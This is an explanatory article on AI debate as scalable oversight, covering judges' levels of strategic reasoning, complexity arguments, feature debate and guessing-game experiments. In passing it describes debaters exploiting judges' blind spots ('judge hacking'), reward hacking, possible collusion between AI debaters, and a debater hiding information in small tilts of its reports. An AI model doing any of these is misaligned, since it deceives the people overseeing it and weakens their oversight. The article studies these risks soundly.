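# How many levels of strategic reasoning human judges can follow in AI debate

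## AI debate and levels of strategic reasoning

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check. Two systems argue for competing answers to a question, and a human judge, who may know far less than either system, decides which wins. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method as a way to train systems more capable than the people overseeing them.

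The debaters choose what to say in order to win the verdict. A judge may therefore need to think about the debaters as well as the question, including why one side raised a particular objection, what it left out, and which reply it expected. Economists who study games classify this kind of thinking into levels by how many steps of "what will the other player do?" a person takes before acting.

### When people cannot check an answer

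Developers commonly train AI systems on human judgements. People compare outputs and say which are better, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Irving and colleagues sort tasks by what a person must be able to do. For some tasks, such as labelling a photograph, a person can show the system how. For others, a person cannot give a demonstration but can recognise a good performance, and their example is a robot doing a backflip. Training on human judgements becomes difficult when a person cannot recognise a good answer either, because the behaviour is too unfamiliar or the flaw too subtle.

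*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) discusses larger tasks, namely research questions that would take a person five to fifteen days. A supervisor who had to redo that work to check each answer would gain little from the system.

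*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) notes that people's judgements are limited by their biases, as well as by their expertise and time. It also points out that a system can mislead people without intending to. A system trained only on human approval may have no notion of truth apart from the answers that people rate highly, and some wrong answers look very good to people.

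Scalable oversight refers to methods people use to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. In debate, one such method, a second system about as capable as the first looks for flaws in the first one's work. The first system can reply, because a reported flaw may be mistaken or invented. Ideally, the exchange continues until it reaches a point small enough for a person to settle.

### The debate game

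In a debate, two AI systems, conventionally called Alice and Bob, receive the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

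Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. A judge who stopped here would choose Bob, because Bali sounds warmer. Alice then objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The judge had not thought of that and now prefers Alaska. Bob replies that an expedited passport service takes only two weeks, so Bali is still possible. If Alice has no further answer, Bob wins.

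The judge could have felt sure of the answer at every stage of this exchange and would have been wrong at least once. The debate therefore continues, even if the judge feels ready to decide, until one debater no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind and resigns.

The transcript also leaves out nearly everything that bears on the choice, including the beaches and the weather in Alaska in summer. Irving and Askell sketch another route the same debate might have taken. Alice objects that Bali is too hot, and Bob answers that the judge prefers too hot to too cold. Alice then says that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, but Bob points out that it is January, and Alice loses again. A skilled debater picks the line of argument most likely to win. If Alice could have raised either objection, chose the passport and still lost, the judge has some evidence that the heat objection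 would have lost too. One short path can then stand in for the whole tree of possible arguments, an idea that Irving and colleagues support with an argument from complexity theory. The evidence is weaker if Alice is a weak debater, because she may have missed the winning objection.

In the original proposal, both debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. For experiments, Irving and colleagues instead assign one debater the true answer and the other a false one, to test whether honesty wins. The proposal depends on their claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they leave the question of where this holds to experiments.

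### The verdict as a training reward

During training, the judge's verdict becomes the reward, a number that the training process uses to make the winning debater's kind of statement more likely and the losing debater's less likely. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), Alice proposes a solution, Bob criticises it, and a weaker AI model stands in for the human judge. The judge model votes eight times. Alice's reward, *r*, is the share of votes she receives, and Bob's is 1 − *r*, so if six votes go to Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. The two rewards add up to one, but subtracting a half from each would make the game zero-sum without changing either debater's best strategy.

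No separate measure of truth enters this calculation, so debaters learn to produce whatever the judge rewards. The consequences depend heavily on the kind of mistake the judge makes. Suppose a judge picks the wrong side in one debate out of ten, at random. The debater with the true answer then wins 90% of the time, so arguing for the true answer is still the better strategy. Now suppose the judge rejects any holiday destination as soon as somebody mentions paperwork, whatever the reply. A debater can then win by mentioning paperwork, whether or not the problem is real, and training will make debaters mention it constantly.

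A predictable error of this sort may ruin the method even if it is rare in everyday life. A post from the UK AI Security Institute, *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, explains that trained debaters may steer towards strange questions that people seldom meet, and that most of those questions may fall within the small fraction that people get wrong. Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, makes a similar point about debaters steering arguments into a judge's blind spots. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, call exploiting a judge's biases and prior beliefs "judge hacking".

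Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict human judges' decisions, so that most debates need no human judge. The predictor would then learn any habit the judges share, and debaters could practise against it for much longer. In a blog post that shares its title with the 2026 paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton conjecture more generally that strong optimisation will find and exploit flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training counteracts this.

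If Alice invents a paperwork problem in a debate, her opponent Bob has a reason to expose it. But Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one. Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier that would extend a strong judge's good reasoning but magnify a weak judge's weakness. They suspect that a threshold of ability separates the two cases, though they say this intuition could be wrong.

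Researchers compare debate with consultancy to find out what the opponent contributes. In consultancy, one AI system argues for one answer without an opponent. In the version that Carro and colleagues describe, the experimenters assign the consultant an answer, which may be true or false, and the judge questions the consultant before deciding. The judge may suspect a trick, but nobody else in the exchange gains by pointing it out. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* compares both debate and consultancy with a simpler baseline, in which the judge answers the question without help from an AI system.

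### Levels, best responses and equilibrium

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each participant's result depends on the others' actions as well as their own. A best response is the action that gives a player the highest expected payoff, given what that player believes the others will do. A best response can still lose if that belief is wrong.

The level-k model describes how people might arrive at such beliefs. A level-0 player does not reason strategically and picks at random or chooses whatever comes to mind. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and chooses the best response to that. A level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1, and so on. In the basic model, every player believes that all the others reason exactly one step less.

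A guessing game illustrates levels of strategic reasoning. Each member of a large group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to half the average wins. Level-0 players guess at random, so their average is about 50. A level-1 player therefore picks 25, a level-2 player picks 12.5, and a level-3 player picks 6.25. In general, a level-*k* player picks 50 divided by 2 to the power *k*.

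The cognitive hierarchy model starts from the same level 0 as the level-k model, but each higher-level player best-responds to a mixture of all the lower levels instead of only the level directly below. The two models agree about level 1, because only level 0 is below it, but they differ at level 2. If a cognitive-hierarchy player at level 2 thinks that half the group is at level 0 and half at level 1, the expected average is halfway between 50 and 25, or 37.5. The best guess is then 18.75 instead of the level-k model's 12.5, because including level-0 players raises the expected average.

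In both models, a person's level depends on her beliefs about other people as well as her own ability. A mathematician who can follow every step of the reasoning may still guess 25 if she thinks everyone else in the room is at level 0. So if someone uses few levels in an experiment, that alone does not show that she couldn't have reasoned further.

An equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium, is a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others, so nobody gains by changing alone. In the guessing game's equilibrium, everybody picks 0. Level-k guesses get closer to 0 as k increases, but they don't reach it at any finite k.

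The same ideas apply to a holiday debate that stops after the two opening answers. Assume the judge can correctly rank any two destinations. If Alice expects Bob to name a place at random, Alaska may be good enough, since it will beat many places. If she expects Bob to search for a destination that beats Alaska, her only safe opening is the best destination of all. Bob then has nothing better to offer, so the debate is in equilibrium and Alice's answer is the right one. Buhl and colleagues generalize this into a requirement for any debate protocol. When both debaters play best responses, both should be honest, and no dishonest answer should earn more.

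That result depends on the judge. The judge's habits are effectively part of the game's rules, so different habits produce a different equilibrium. If the judge always preferred the hotter place, Alice would do best to name the hottest place available, even if it would make a bad holiday. Repeated play against copies of themselves, with a reward after each game, may move the debaters towards an equilibrium without conscious reasoning through the levels. A human judge has far less practice and must reach each verdict from a single transcript.

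### Nested beliefs and the judge's task

Reasoning above level 1 involves nested beliefs, or beliefs about beliefs. A level-1 player in the guessing game only has to predict what the others will pick. A level-2 player believes that the others believe that everyone else is guessing at random. In a debate, nested beliefs can involve several parties, as in "Alice thinks Bob expects the judge to doubt her".

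Alice might raise the passport objection because she expects the judge not to know about the expedited service. A judge who suspects this holds a belief about Alice's belief about the judge's own knowledge. If Alice foresaw the suspicion, that adds one more level. A judge may understand who believes what at every level and still not see which answer deserves to win.

A judge may not have to do any of this. The judge in the holiday debate could weigh passport times and temperatures as if nobody had selected them, and rely on Bob to catch whatever Alice distorts. If Bob does so reliably, the judge might do well enough without reasoning about either debater's strategy. If not, the judge may have to ask why Alice chose that objection and what Alice left out, and perhaps whether Alice planned for a judge who would ask these questions.

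Much of the theory of debate represents limited reasoners by limiting how much they can compute. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* lists as an open problem whether other models of limited rationality would predict different equilibria. Level-k and cognitive hierarchy are two such models. No known study measures the level at which a judge reasons inside an AI debate, so any answer has to be inferred by combining research on games with research on debates. It depends on how much reasoning about the debaters the judge needs to do and how much people can do.

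## What a debate requires the judge to work out

### Transcript depth, inference depth and nested beliefs

A debate can be deep in several senses, and each makes a different demand on the judge. Transcript depth is the number of alternating claims and replies. The holiday debate reached a depth of four: Alaska, Bali, the passport objection and the expedited service. Inference depth is the number of steps of reasoning about the debaters' incentives that a judge needs to read the transcript correctly. A judge needs no such steps if they can look up passport times and rank the two destinations, but needs at least one if they have to ask why Alice brought up passports and never mentioned the weather.

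The arguments themselves may also be about nested beliefs. Suppose the question is whether an art dealer committed fraud, and Alice argues that the dealer knew the buyer thought a painting was genuine. The judge must keep track of that belief to follow her argument, but doesn't have to reason about either debater's strategy. If Alice can produce a letter in which the dealer admits knowing what the buyer thought, the judge only has to read the letter.

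These quantities can vary separately. A game of Go may last several hundred moves without including any claims about beliefs, while the fraud argument states a nested belief in one sentence. A very short debate may require a lot of reasoning about incentives if a debater chose not to mention the important fact. Most debate theory concerns transcript depth. Experiments with strategic games bear mainly on inference depth, and tests in which people read stories about who believes what bear on the beliefs stated inside arguments.

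### Why a long debate can be easy to judge

Irving and colleagues defend long debates with an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program, *H*, that reads a question *q* and answers yes or no. *H* runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of its input's length, but the debaters have no such limit. The class of questions that *H* and the debaters can settle together depends on how many moves the debaters make before *H* decides.

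| Moves | The answer is yes if | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| a fixed number, n | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | ΣₙP |
| a number that grows polynomially with the length of q | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | PSPACE |

With no moves, *H* works alone and can settle only the questions in P, which a polynomial-time program can answer. With one move, Alice gives *H* some *x* to check. The symbol ∃ means "there exists", so the answer is yes if there is some *x* that *H* would accept. Questions of this kind make up NP. For example, filling in a huge sudoku may take a very long time, but checking a completed grid is quick.

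With two moves, Bob can reply to Alice. The symbol ∀ means "for all", so Alice now needs an *x* that wins against every *y* Bob could choose. Each further move adds another symbol to those at the front of the formula, ∃ for Alice's choices and ∀ for Bob's. If the number of moves may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. *H* has more moves to read in the later rows of the table, but it still runs in polynomial time.

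A debate can let a weak judge settle a question that is too large to check directly, such as how many primes there are among the first million or so numbers. Alice states a total and how many of those primes are in the lower half of the range, which also fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, Bob picks again, and after about 20 splits one number is left, which Alice has counted as either prime or not prime. The judge tests that number and names the winner. Doubling the range adds only one more split.

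If Alice's total is right, she can answer truthfully at every split and Bob will never find a false half. If it is wrong, Bob can follow the error through the splits to a single number. The judge can do the subtraction and test that number without understanding any of this, because whoever designed the game had already worked out the debaters' incentives and built the result into the rule for choosing a winner.

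Irving and colleagues' example of Go works the same way. The program AlphaZero plays Go far better than any person, and nobody much weaker than it can tell whether a move it recommends is good. But a second copy of the program can answer with a countermove, the first can respond to that, and so on until the game is over. A novice can then count the score to see who won. Professional games very rarely last more than 400 moves, so the transcript depth may be in the hundreds, but the inference depth is zero.

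The novice needs more than the score, however, to conclude that the winner's opening move was good. As in the holiday debate, a single line of play is good evidence only if both sides are strong. So naming the winner and learning the answer to the original question can require different amounts of reasoning. During training the judge only has to name the winner, and the designers can consider whether the debaters play well enough for the result to be meaningful.

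In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove that for any problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits of the transcript the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. For an input of a million bits, it is around 20. The proof uses cross-examination, in which one debater writes out the reasoning and the other names one faulty step for the judge to check. If the opponent cannot point to a step that fails, the judge accepts all of the reasoning after reading almost none of it. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and the paper leaves open whether debates between real language models would need so little reading.

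All of these results assume a judge who carries out a fixed procedure without mistakes. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski imagines somebody checking delivery routes who forgets to check the distance and approves any route that the AI system describes as "democratic" or "peaceful". A single opening statement may be enough to lead that person to a wrong verdict. While debating the essay with Demski in its comments, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed that the PSPACE argument gives an intuition for how strongly debate amplifies a judge's abilities but proves nothing about safety on messier questions.

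### What Bob's silence implies

Irving and colleagues also describe a game that leaves the judge with more to work out. Two debaters can see a photograph of a cat or a dog, but the judge cannot. They argue about which animal it shows, and each may reveal only one pixel to the judge during the debate. They can say whatever they like, but they cannot fake a pixel.

Suppose the photograph shows a cat, and Alice says the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue that it shows a dog, replies that the dog is playing in grass and the green spot is a blade of it. Alice points out that if it were grass, there would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They carry on until they disagree about the colour of one pixel, and Alice reveals it and wins.

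Most of the time, though, nobody has to reveal anything. If Alice says that a certain pixel is green and Bob knows that it is brown, he can reveal it and win. Irving and colleagues conclude that "not spending it is an admission that Alice is telling the truth." To draw that conclusion from the transcript, the judge needs to believe several things about Bob:

1. Bob knows the colour of the pixel. He can see the photograph, but he may have missed a small detail.
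2. He can still reveal a pixel. If he has already used his only one, his silence means nothing.
3. He wants to win. Human players sometimes go easy on each other, and two AI systems might do the same if they had an incentive to collude.
4. He expects the judge to rule against Alice if he exposes her. If he thinks the judge would forgive a false remark about one pixel, he has little reason to bother.
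5. He has no better use for the pixel. He might be saving it for a more damaging claim later on.

If all of this holds, Bob would have revealed the pixel had Alice been lying. He did not reveal it, so she was telling the truth. This reasoning is short, but it includes a nested belief, since the judge has to think about what Bob expects the judge to do. To trust Alice before Bob has had a chance to reply, the judge must add another layer and believe that Alice expects Bob to expect the judge to punish a lie.

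Bob's expectation that the judge will punish Alice may be the least reliable step when the judge is human. Irving and colleagues want a debater to lose if one flaw is exposed, even if the debater's other arguments stand, but they suspect that people may find this unintuitive. If Bob shows that one of Alice's points was misleading, the judge may still be tempted to believe another that is emotionally convincing. Once Bob learns that judges behave like this, he has less reason to expose small lies, and his silence becomes weaker evidence that Alice told none.

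The judge can skip the whole chain of reasoning, reducing the inference depth to zero, by following an instruction such as "Treat a claim about a pixel as true unless the opponent reveals that pixel." But the instruction is reliable only if the beliefs behind it are correct. If Bob were inattentive, the judge would accept every lie Alice told about a pixel.

Irving and colleagues built a website for this game and played it informally. They found it extremely difficult to lie when the players knew how to play. It probably helps that a pixel has a definite colour and that everybody can see whether Bob has revealed it. In free-text debates, Bob is rarely silent, because he can always change the subject. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that dishonest debaters in such debates could often avoid giving precise answers and steer the discussion away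 from the weak parts of their case. The judge then has to decide whether a reply answers the claim before concluding anything from a failure to rebut it.

### Claims that nobody challenges

Demski objects that the PSPACE argument requires "some strange behavior" from the judge. When Alice and Bob count primes, the judge tests one number and accepts the rest of Alice's figures because Bob did not dispute them. Demski says the judge must treat claims about large computations as true until somebody disproves them, and must assume that at least one debater is honest.

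If neither debater is reliable, the method fails quickly. Suppose Alice's total is wrong because she miscounted the lower half of the range. Bob, who is no better at counting, disputes her figure for the upper half, which is correct. Alice can defend that figure all the way down to a single number, so she wins with a false total. The judge did everything correctly but could not have found the mistake from the arithmetic on the page.

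Demski would rather have the judge weigh each claim on its merits, without assuming that the debaters could defend it if challenged. He pairs this judge with a different scoring rule, and thinks this debate would naturally handle only problems in NP. A judge who infers nothing from what the opponent left unchallenged gives up much of the power that long debates are supposed to provide.

Shah replied that the judge can trust the search for counterarguments. If both debaters play as well as possible, Bob has looked for the best objection to each of Alice's claims, because finding one would win him the debate. If he raises none, the judge may assume that no good objection exists. Demski asked how a person could verify that the debaters had played optimally, since doing so is itself an enormous computation. Shah answered that the unchallenged claims are true in equilibrium. Demski agreed that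 a judge who already has a debate system in equilibrium effectively has a way to check them, but he did not accept Shah's whole argument.

So their disagreement is largely about whether the debaters have reached that equilibrium, which a judge can't establish from a single transcript. Developers might be able to establish it in other ways, such as by testing the debaters on questions with known answers, and then tell the judge how much to trust an unchallenged claim.

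Even with excellent debaters, some true answers have no convincing argument behind them. Demski's example is what Plato ate for lunch two days before he met Socrates. Suppose it was fish, and no record survives. Shah says the debate should reach the answer that nobody can tell from the available information. If the opponent claims to know better, the honest debater can challenge them to prove it, and they will fail. In Shah's view, if both sides play optimally, the failure to produce evidence is itself evidence that none is available.

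Shah and Demski also consider a worst case in which every argument, honest or dishonest, has some rebuttal that would convince the judge. The last claim in the transcript would then be unchallenged only because the debate ended there. Shah argues that in this case no scoring method based on the judge's opinion could make honesty the only equilibrium. Demski suspects that a sufficiently intelligent opponent could find a convincing rebuttal to anything, and hopes that honest rebuttals are easier to find during training.

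Demski had raised the judge's role earlier in a forum question, *How should AI debate be judged?* (abramdemski, 2020). Paul Christiano, a co-author of the original debate proposal, answered with a rule that depends on how many moves remain. If none remain, the judge should make a best guess from what the debaters have said. If N + 1 moves remain and nobody challenges anything, the judge should assume that each debater could have defended every statement in a debate of length N. A claim that Bob leaves unchallenged with ten moves left therefore deserves more trust than one Alice makes in her closing statement.

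Christiano added that this assumption is false early in training, when the debaters have not yet learned to catch each other out. Even at the end of training, the judge can conclude only that neither debater expected to gain much from a challenge. He said it was an open research question how much more the judge should believe about a claim on that basis. At the time, his team told its judges to assume that both debaters' answers were reasonable.

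Reasoning about the debaters can also harm training. If Alice always chooses her answer first and both debaters are skilled, she will usually take the best answer and leave Bob to defend a worse one. A judge who knows this will tend to favour Alice whatever she says. Demski worried that such a prior would seriously weaken the training signal, because Alice could then win without supporting her claims.

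### Face-value, incentive-aware and anticipating judges

Judges can differ in how far they carry this reasoning. Suppose Bob is arguing for a hotel in Bali and has its inspection certificate, which gives a score from 0 to 100. The judge knows that Bob has the certificate and considers every score equally likely. Bob cannot forge the certificate and Alice cannot get a copy, but Bob can choose whether to show it, and he leaves it out.

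A face-value judge weighs the evidence shown as if nobody had selected it. This judge treats the missing certificate as an accident and still estimates the score at the average, 50. If Bob expects a face-value judge, he should show any score above 50 and hide any score below it.

An incentive-aware judge takes into account that debaters choose what to say and what to omit in order to win. This judge works out that Bob would have shown a score above 50, so the hidden score must be between 0 and 50, and the best estimate is 25. This changes Bob's best plan. If he hides a score of 40, the judge will assume 25, so he does better to show it. He should hide only scores below 25.

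An anticipating judge also accounts for debaters who plan around an incentive-aware judge. This judge expects Bob to show any score above 25 and therefore takes a missing certificate to mean a score of about 12.5. The estimates halve at each step, as the guesses did in the guessing game. If this reasoning continued forever, the judge would assume a score of 0 and Bob would have to show every certificate.

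The best estimate depends on what kind of judge Bob expects to face, so a more suspicious judge isn't always more accurate. If Bob is planning for a face-value judge, the scores he hides average 25, and an anticipating judge, who assumes an average of 12.5, guesses too low.

Economists study a similar problem in sender-receiver games, in which an informed player sends a message to an uninformed player, who then acts on it. *Cheap Talk Games* (Hsieh and Wang, 2016) uses a version in which the sender sees a number from 1 to 3 and reports a number to the receiver, but may lie. The receiver then picks a number and earns most by matching the true one. In the rounds with a conflict of interest, the sender earns most if the receiver picks one more than the true number.

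In Hsieh and Wang's numbering, a level-0 sender tells the truth and a level-0 receiver believes it. A level-1 sender exploits that trust by reporting 2, 3 and 3 when the true numbers are 1, 2 and 3. A level-1 receiver corrects for the exaggeration by picking 1 after hearing 2, and 2 after hearing 3. A level-2 sender expects this correction and always reports 3. A level-2 receiver therefore learns nothing from a report of 3 and picks the middle number, 2, as the safest choice. Hsieh and Wang trace the truthful starting point to Crawford's 2003 work and the rest of the derivation to Wang, Spezio and Camerer's 2010 work.

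Under this numbering, the face-value judge is at level 0, the incentive-aware judge at level 1 and the anticipating judge at level 2. But each new level contains two best responses, one by the sender and one by the receiver. If each best response counts as its own level, and level 0 is a Bob who shows or omits certificates without any strategy, the judges are at levels 1, 3 and 5.

| Judge | Plan the judge expects from Bob | Estimate if the certificate is missing | Sender-receiver label | Best responses counted one by one |
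|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face-value | No strategy | 50 | 0 | 1 |
| Incentive-aware | Hides scores below 50 | 25 | 1 | 3 |
| Anticipating | Hides scores below 25 | 12.5 | 2 | 5 |

The steps missing from the last column are Bob's plans. In the sequence of best responses, hiding scores below 50 is second and hiding scores below 25 is fourth.

The choice of numbering affects comparisons with other games. A level-2 player in the guessing game has made two best responses, while a level-2 receiver is five best responses from the non-strategic starting point. Someone who stops at level 2 in the guessing game would therefore not necessarily be an anticipating judge. Counting every best response may exaggerate the difference, though, because it counts a face-value judge as one step up even though that judge does no strategic thinking. Names such as "face-value judge" and "anticipating judge" avoid this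 ambiguity.

Now suppose Alice has a copy of the certificate too. Bob shows the certificate if the score is above 50, and Alice shows it if the score is below 50, so a face-value judge learns the score either way. An informed opponent can spare the judge the extra reasoning, as long as both debaters have time to show everything that matters.

### Feature debate

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study how much time that takes. In their model, feature debate, the world is a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the debate is about the value of some function *f* of those features. The two debaters know every feature. They announce their answers, a₁ and a₂, simultaneously and then take turns revealing one feature at a time, for N turns each. The model leaves out lying because an opponent could point out a lie, and the judge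 could then check the feature and penalise the liar.

At the end, the judge calculates the expected value of *f* given the revealed features:

f̂ = E[f | revealed features]

This is the posterior mean, the average of *f* over the worlds that fit what the debaters have shown, weighted by how likely each world was at the start. The first debater's reward is |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|, and the second debater gets the negative of that. If the judge's final estimate is 0.8 and the debaters answered 1 and 0, the debater who answered 1 gets 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

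In a footnote, Kovařík and Carey explain that their judge ignores the possibility that somebody selected the evidence strategically. It is therefore a face-value judge, but otherwise an ideal one, since it starts with the exact probability of every possible world and makes no calculation errors. The program that judged Irving and colleagues' experiments with handwritten digits similarly took selected pixels at face value.

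Whenever the debaters' answers differ, one of them wants f̂ to be high and the other wants it to be low. If the debater who wants it high goes first, best play leads the judge to

max min … max min f̂

in which each "max" is a choice of feature by the debater pushing up and each "min" is a choice by the debater pushing down. If the other debater goes first, the order becomes min max … min max, and the result is at least as high. Whoever speaks last has the advantage. Kovařík and Carey show that the debaters' best opening answers are exactly those between the two values, so if the true answer lies outside that range, neither debater will give it.

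If *f* depends on at most N features, N rounds are enough, because either debater can reveal all the relevant features alone, and the judge's estimate then equals the true answer. Neither debater can gain from a false answer, and the judge doesn't have to consider why either debater revealed a feature. With N + 1 relevant features, this is no longer guaranteed. The worst-case error can reach 1, the largest possible, and for some questions the average error can reach one half.

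One difficult kind of question is a conjunction, in which the answer is yes only if several conditions all hold. Suppose the question is whether an aircraft passed all ten of its safety checks, each debater has five turns, and the judge begins by thinking that each check is as likely to have failed as passed. In fact the aircraft passed them all. Alice, arguing for yes, reveals five passes. Bob uses his turns to describe the colour of the seats, which is irrelevant. Five checks remain unknown, so the face-value judge puts the chance that all ten passed at (1/2)⁵, or about 3%, and sides with Bob.

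An incentive-aware judge would do much better. If the aircraft had failed even one check, Bob could have won by revealing it on his first turn. He talked about seats instead, so there was probably no failure to reveal. This is the same inference as in the one-pixel game, and it depends on the same beliefs about what Bob knows and wants. For this kind of question, one step of strategic reasoning can make up for having too few rounds.

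Strategic reasoning does not always help. Kovařík and Carey's other example uses XOR, a function that equals 1 if an odd number of features equal 1, and 0 otherwise. A lamp with twelve switches would work this way if it were on only when an odd number of them were up. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, the judge stays at 50% until the debaters have revealed all twelve, because the last unknown switch could always reverse the answer. With five turns each, the debaters can reveal only ten. An incentive-aware judge can't learn anything from which switches the debaters reveal either, since a debater with the false answer can reveal switches just as freely as one with the true answer.

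A small change makes the judge confidently wrong instead of undecided. Suppose each switch has only a 1% chance of being up, but all twelve happen to be up. After the first debater reveals one, the judge is about 90% sure that the lamp is on, because the other eleven are probably down. After the second debater reveals another, the judge is about 91% sure that it is off. The judge's opinion reverses with each reveal, so whoever speaks last wins the debate.

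Debaters can also use up the available time. Kovařík and Carey construct questions with an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely solution, much like the passport delay and the expedited service. The dishonest debater can mention the problem in one turn, which drops the judge's estimate to zero. The honest debater then needs at least one turn to explain the solution, and several in harsher versions. If the debate ends before then, the judge has heard the problem but not the full solution.

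Some questions suit a face-value judge even when there isn't time to show every argument. If each argument is an independent piece of evidence, the arguments' weights add up in log-odds, and each debater shows the strongest ones. The judge's error then depends on the difference between the two sides' unshown evidence. Suppose Alice has four arguments of weight 3, Bob has two of the same weight, and each may show two. The judge sees six points on each side and calls it a tie, although the full evidence favours Alice by twelve to six. If the two sides had equal amounts of unshown evidence, the judge's estimate would be right.

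Kovařík and Carey also derive a warning sign that doesn't require the judge to reason about anyone's strategy. If designers rerun a debate with the speaking order reversed and the debaters' rewards change a lot, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth.

A feature debate is considered successful if the winning answer is close to the truth. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater usually has many ways of winning with a true answer, and can choose among them for some other purpose. In their formal model, Alice reports a probability at each step of a computation, and the judge overturns a report only if it is wrong by more than a set tolerance. Alice can therefore shift her reports within the tolerance to convey information about a hidden hypothesis that has nothing to do with the question.

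Each tilt conveys very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so a deeper transcript gives Alice more room to do this. In the holiday debate, she might win honestly with Alaska while choosing only true arguments that also make one particular airline look good. A judge could name the right winner without any strategic reasoning, but would need some to notice that Alice was favoring the airline.

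## How many levels people use in strategic games

A judge will notice that Alice keeps favouring one airline only if they think about why she chose her arguments. Since the 1990s, economists have measured how far people carry this kind of thinking. In their experiments, people play simple games for money rather than judging debates, and the experimenter works out from their choices how many steps ahead they were thinking.

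### Inferring depth from a guess

The best-known of these experiments is the guessing game, usually played with a target of two-thirds of the average instead of half. The guesses then fall more slowly, from an average of 50 at level 0 to 33.3 at level 1, 22.2 at level 2 and 14.8 at level 3. A level-*k* player picks 50 × (2/3)ᵏ, and the only equilibrium is still for everyone to pick 0.

The experimenter sees the number a player guesses but not the reasoning behind it. To infer the reasoning, Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, marked out a band around each predicted guess. A guess from 30 to 37 counted as one step of reasoning, 20 to 25 as two, and 13 to 16 as three. The gaps between the bands made the theory testable. If people weren't reasoning in steps, their guesses would fall in the bands and gaps roughly in proportion to their widths. Nagel found significantly more guesses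 inside the bands than that.

Sixty-seven people played her two-thirds version in groups of 15 to 18, and the winner of each round received 20 Deutschmarks (about $13 at the time). In the first round, the average guess was 36.7 and nobody picked 0. Almost half the guesses were close to one or two steps of reasoning, and at most a tenth were at three or more. Another tenth were above 67, which could not have won even if everybody else had picked 100.

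Two-thirds of 36.7 is about 24.5, so the best guess was close to the level-2 number. A player who reasoned all the way to 0 would have been further from the target than one who stopped after two steps.

To count steps, the experimenter also has to know where people start. In the half-average game, a guess of 25 is one step from 50 but two steps from 100, where somebody might start if they were ruling out numbers that can never win. Nagel used two-thirds partly because the two starting points then predict different guesses. She concluded that most people were not starting from 100.

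It is harder to establish how level-0 players behave in other games. In a hide-and-seek game, one player picks a labelled location and the other tries to pick the same one. Crawford and Iriberri explained how people play it by assuming that level-0 players favour labels that stand out. Wolff (2017) ran four experiments to measure which labels stand out. With those measurements, the model no longer explained people's choices. A modified version fitted hide-and-seek well but failed in a related game. Debate has the same difficulty, because nobody has measured what a debater without a strategy would say. The hotel certificate example relies on the assumption that such a debater would show or omit the certificate at random.

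### Newspaper readers and game theorists

In 1997, researchers ran the two-thirds game in two business newspapers, the *Financial Times* and Spain's *Expansión*, and in the German science magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft*. Readers had one or two weeks to reply, and the prizes included flights from London to New York or Chicago, whereas classroom players have a few minutes to think and little money at stake. *One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999) compares these contests with 14 smaller experiments.

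The average guess was 18.9 in the *Financial Times*, 25.5 in *Expansión* and 22.1 in *Spektrum*. The guesses clustered around the same numbers as in the classroom, and also at the equilibrium. Nagel and her colleagues estimated the share of each group at each level by fitting a bell curve around each cluster and treating the remaining guesses as level 0.

| Group | People | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Near the equilibrium |
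|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory students | 86 | 34% | 38% | 18% | 10% | 0% |
| Students in class | 138 | 31% | 20% | 27% | 9% | 14% |
| Students with a week at home | 119 | 23% | 22% | 12% | 36% | 7% |
| Internet newsgroup | 150 | 25% | 12% | 19% | 13% | 30% |
| Newspaper and magazine readers | 7,889 | 27% | 11% | 23% | 12% | 27% |
| Game theorists, economists and their students | 146 | 11% | 17% | 10% | 8% | 55% |

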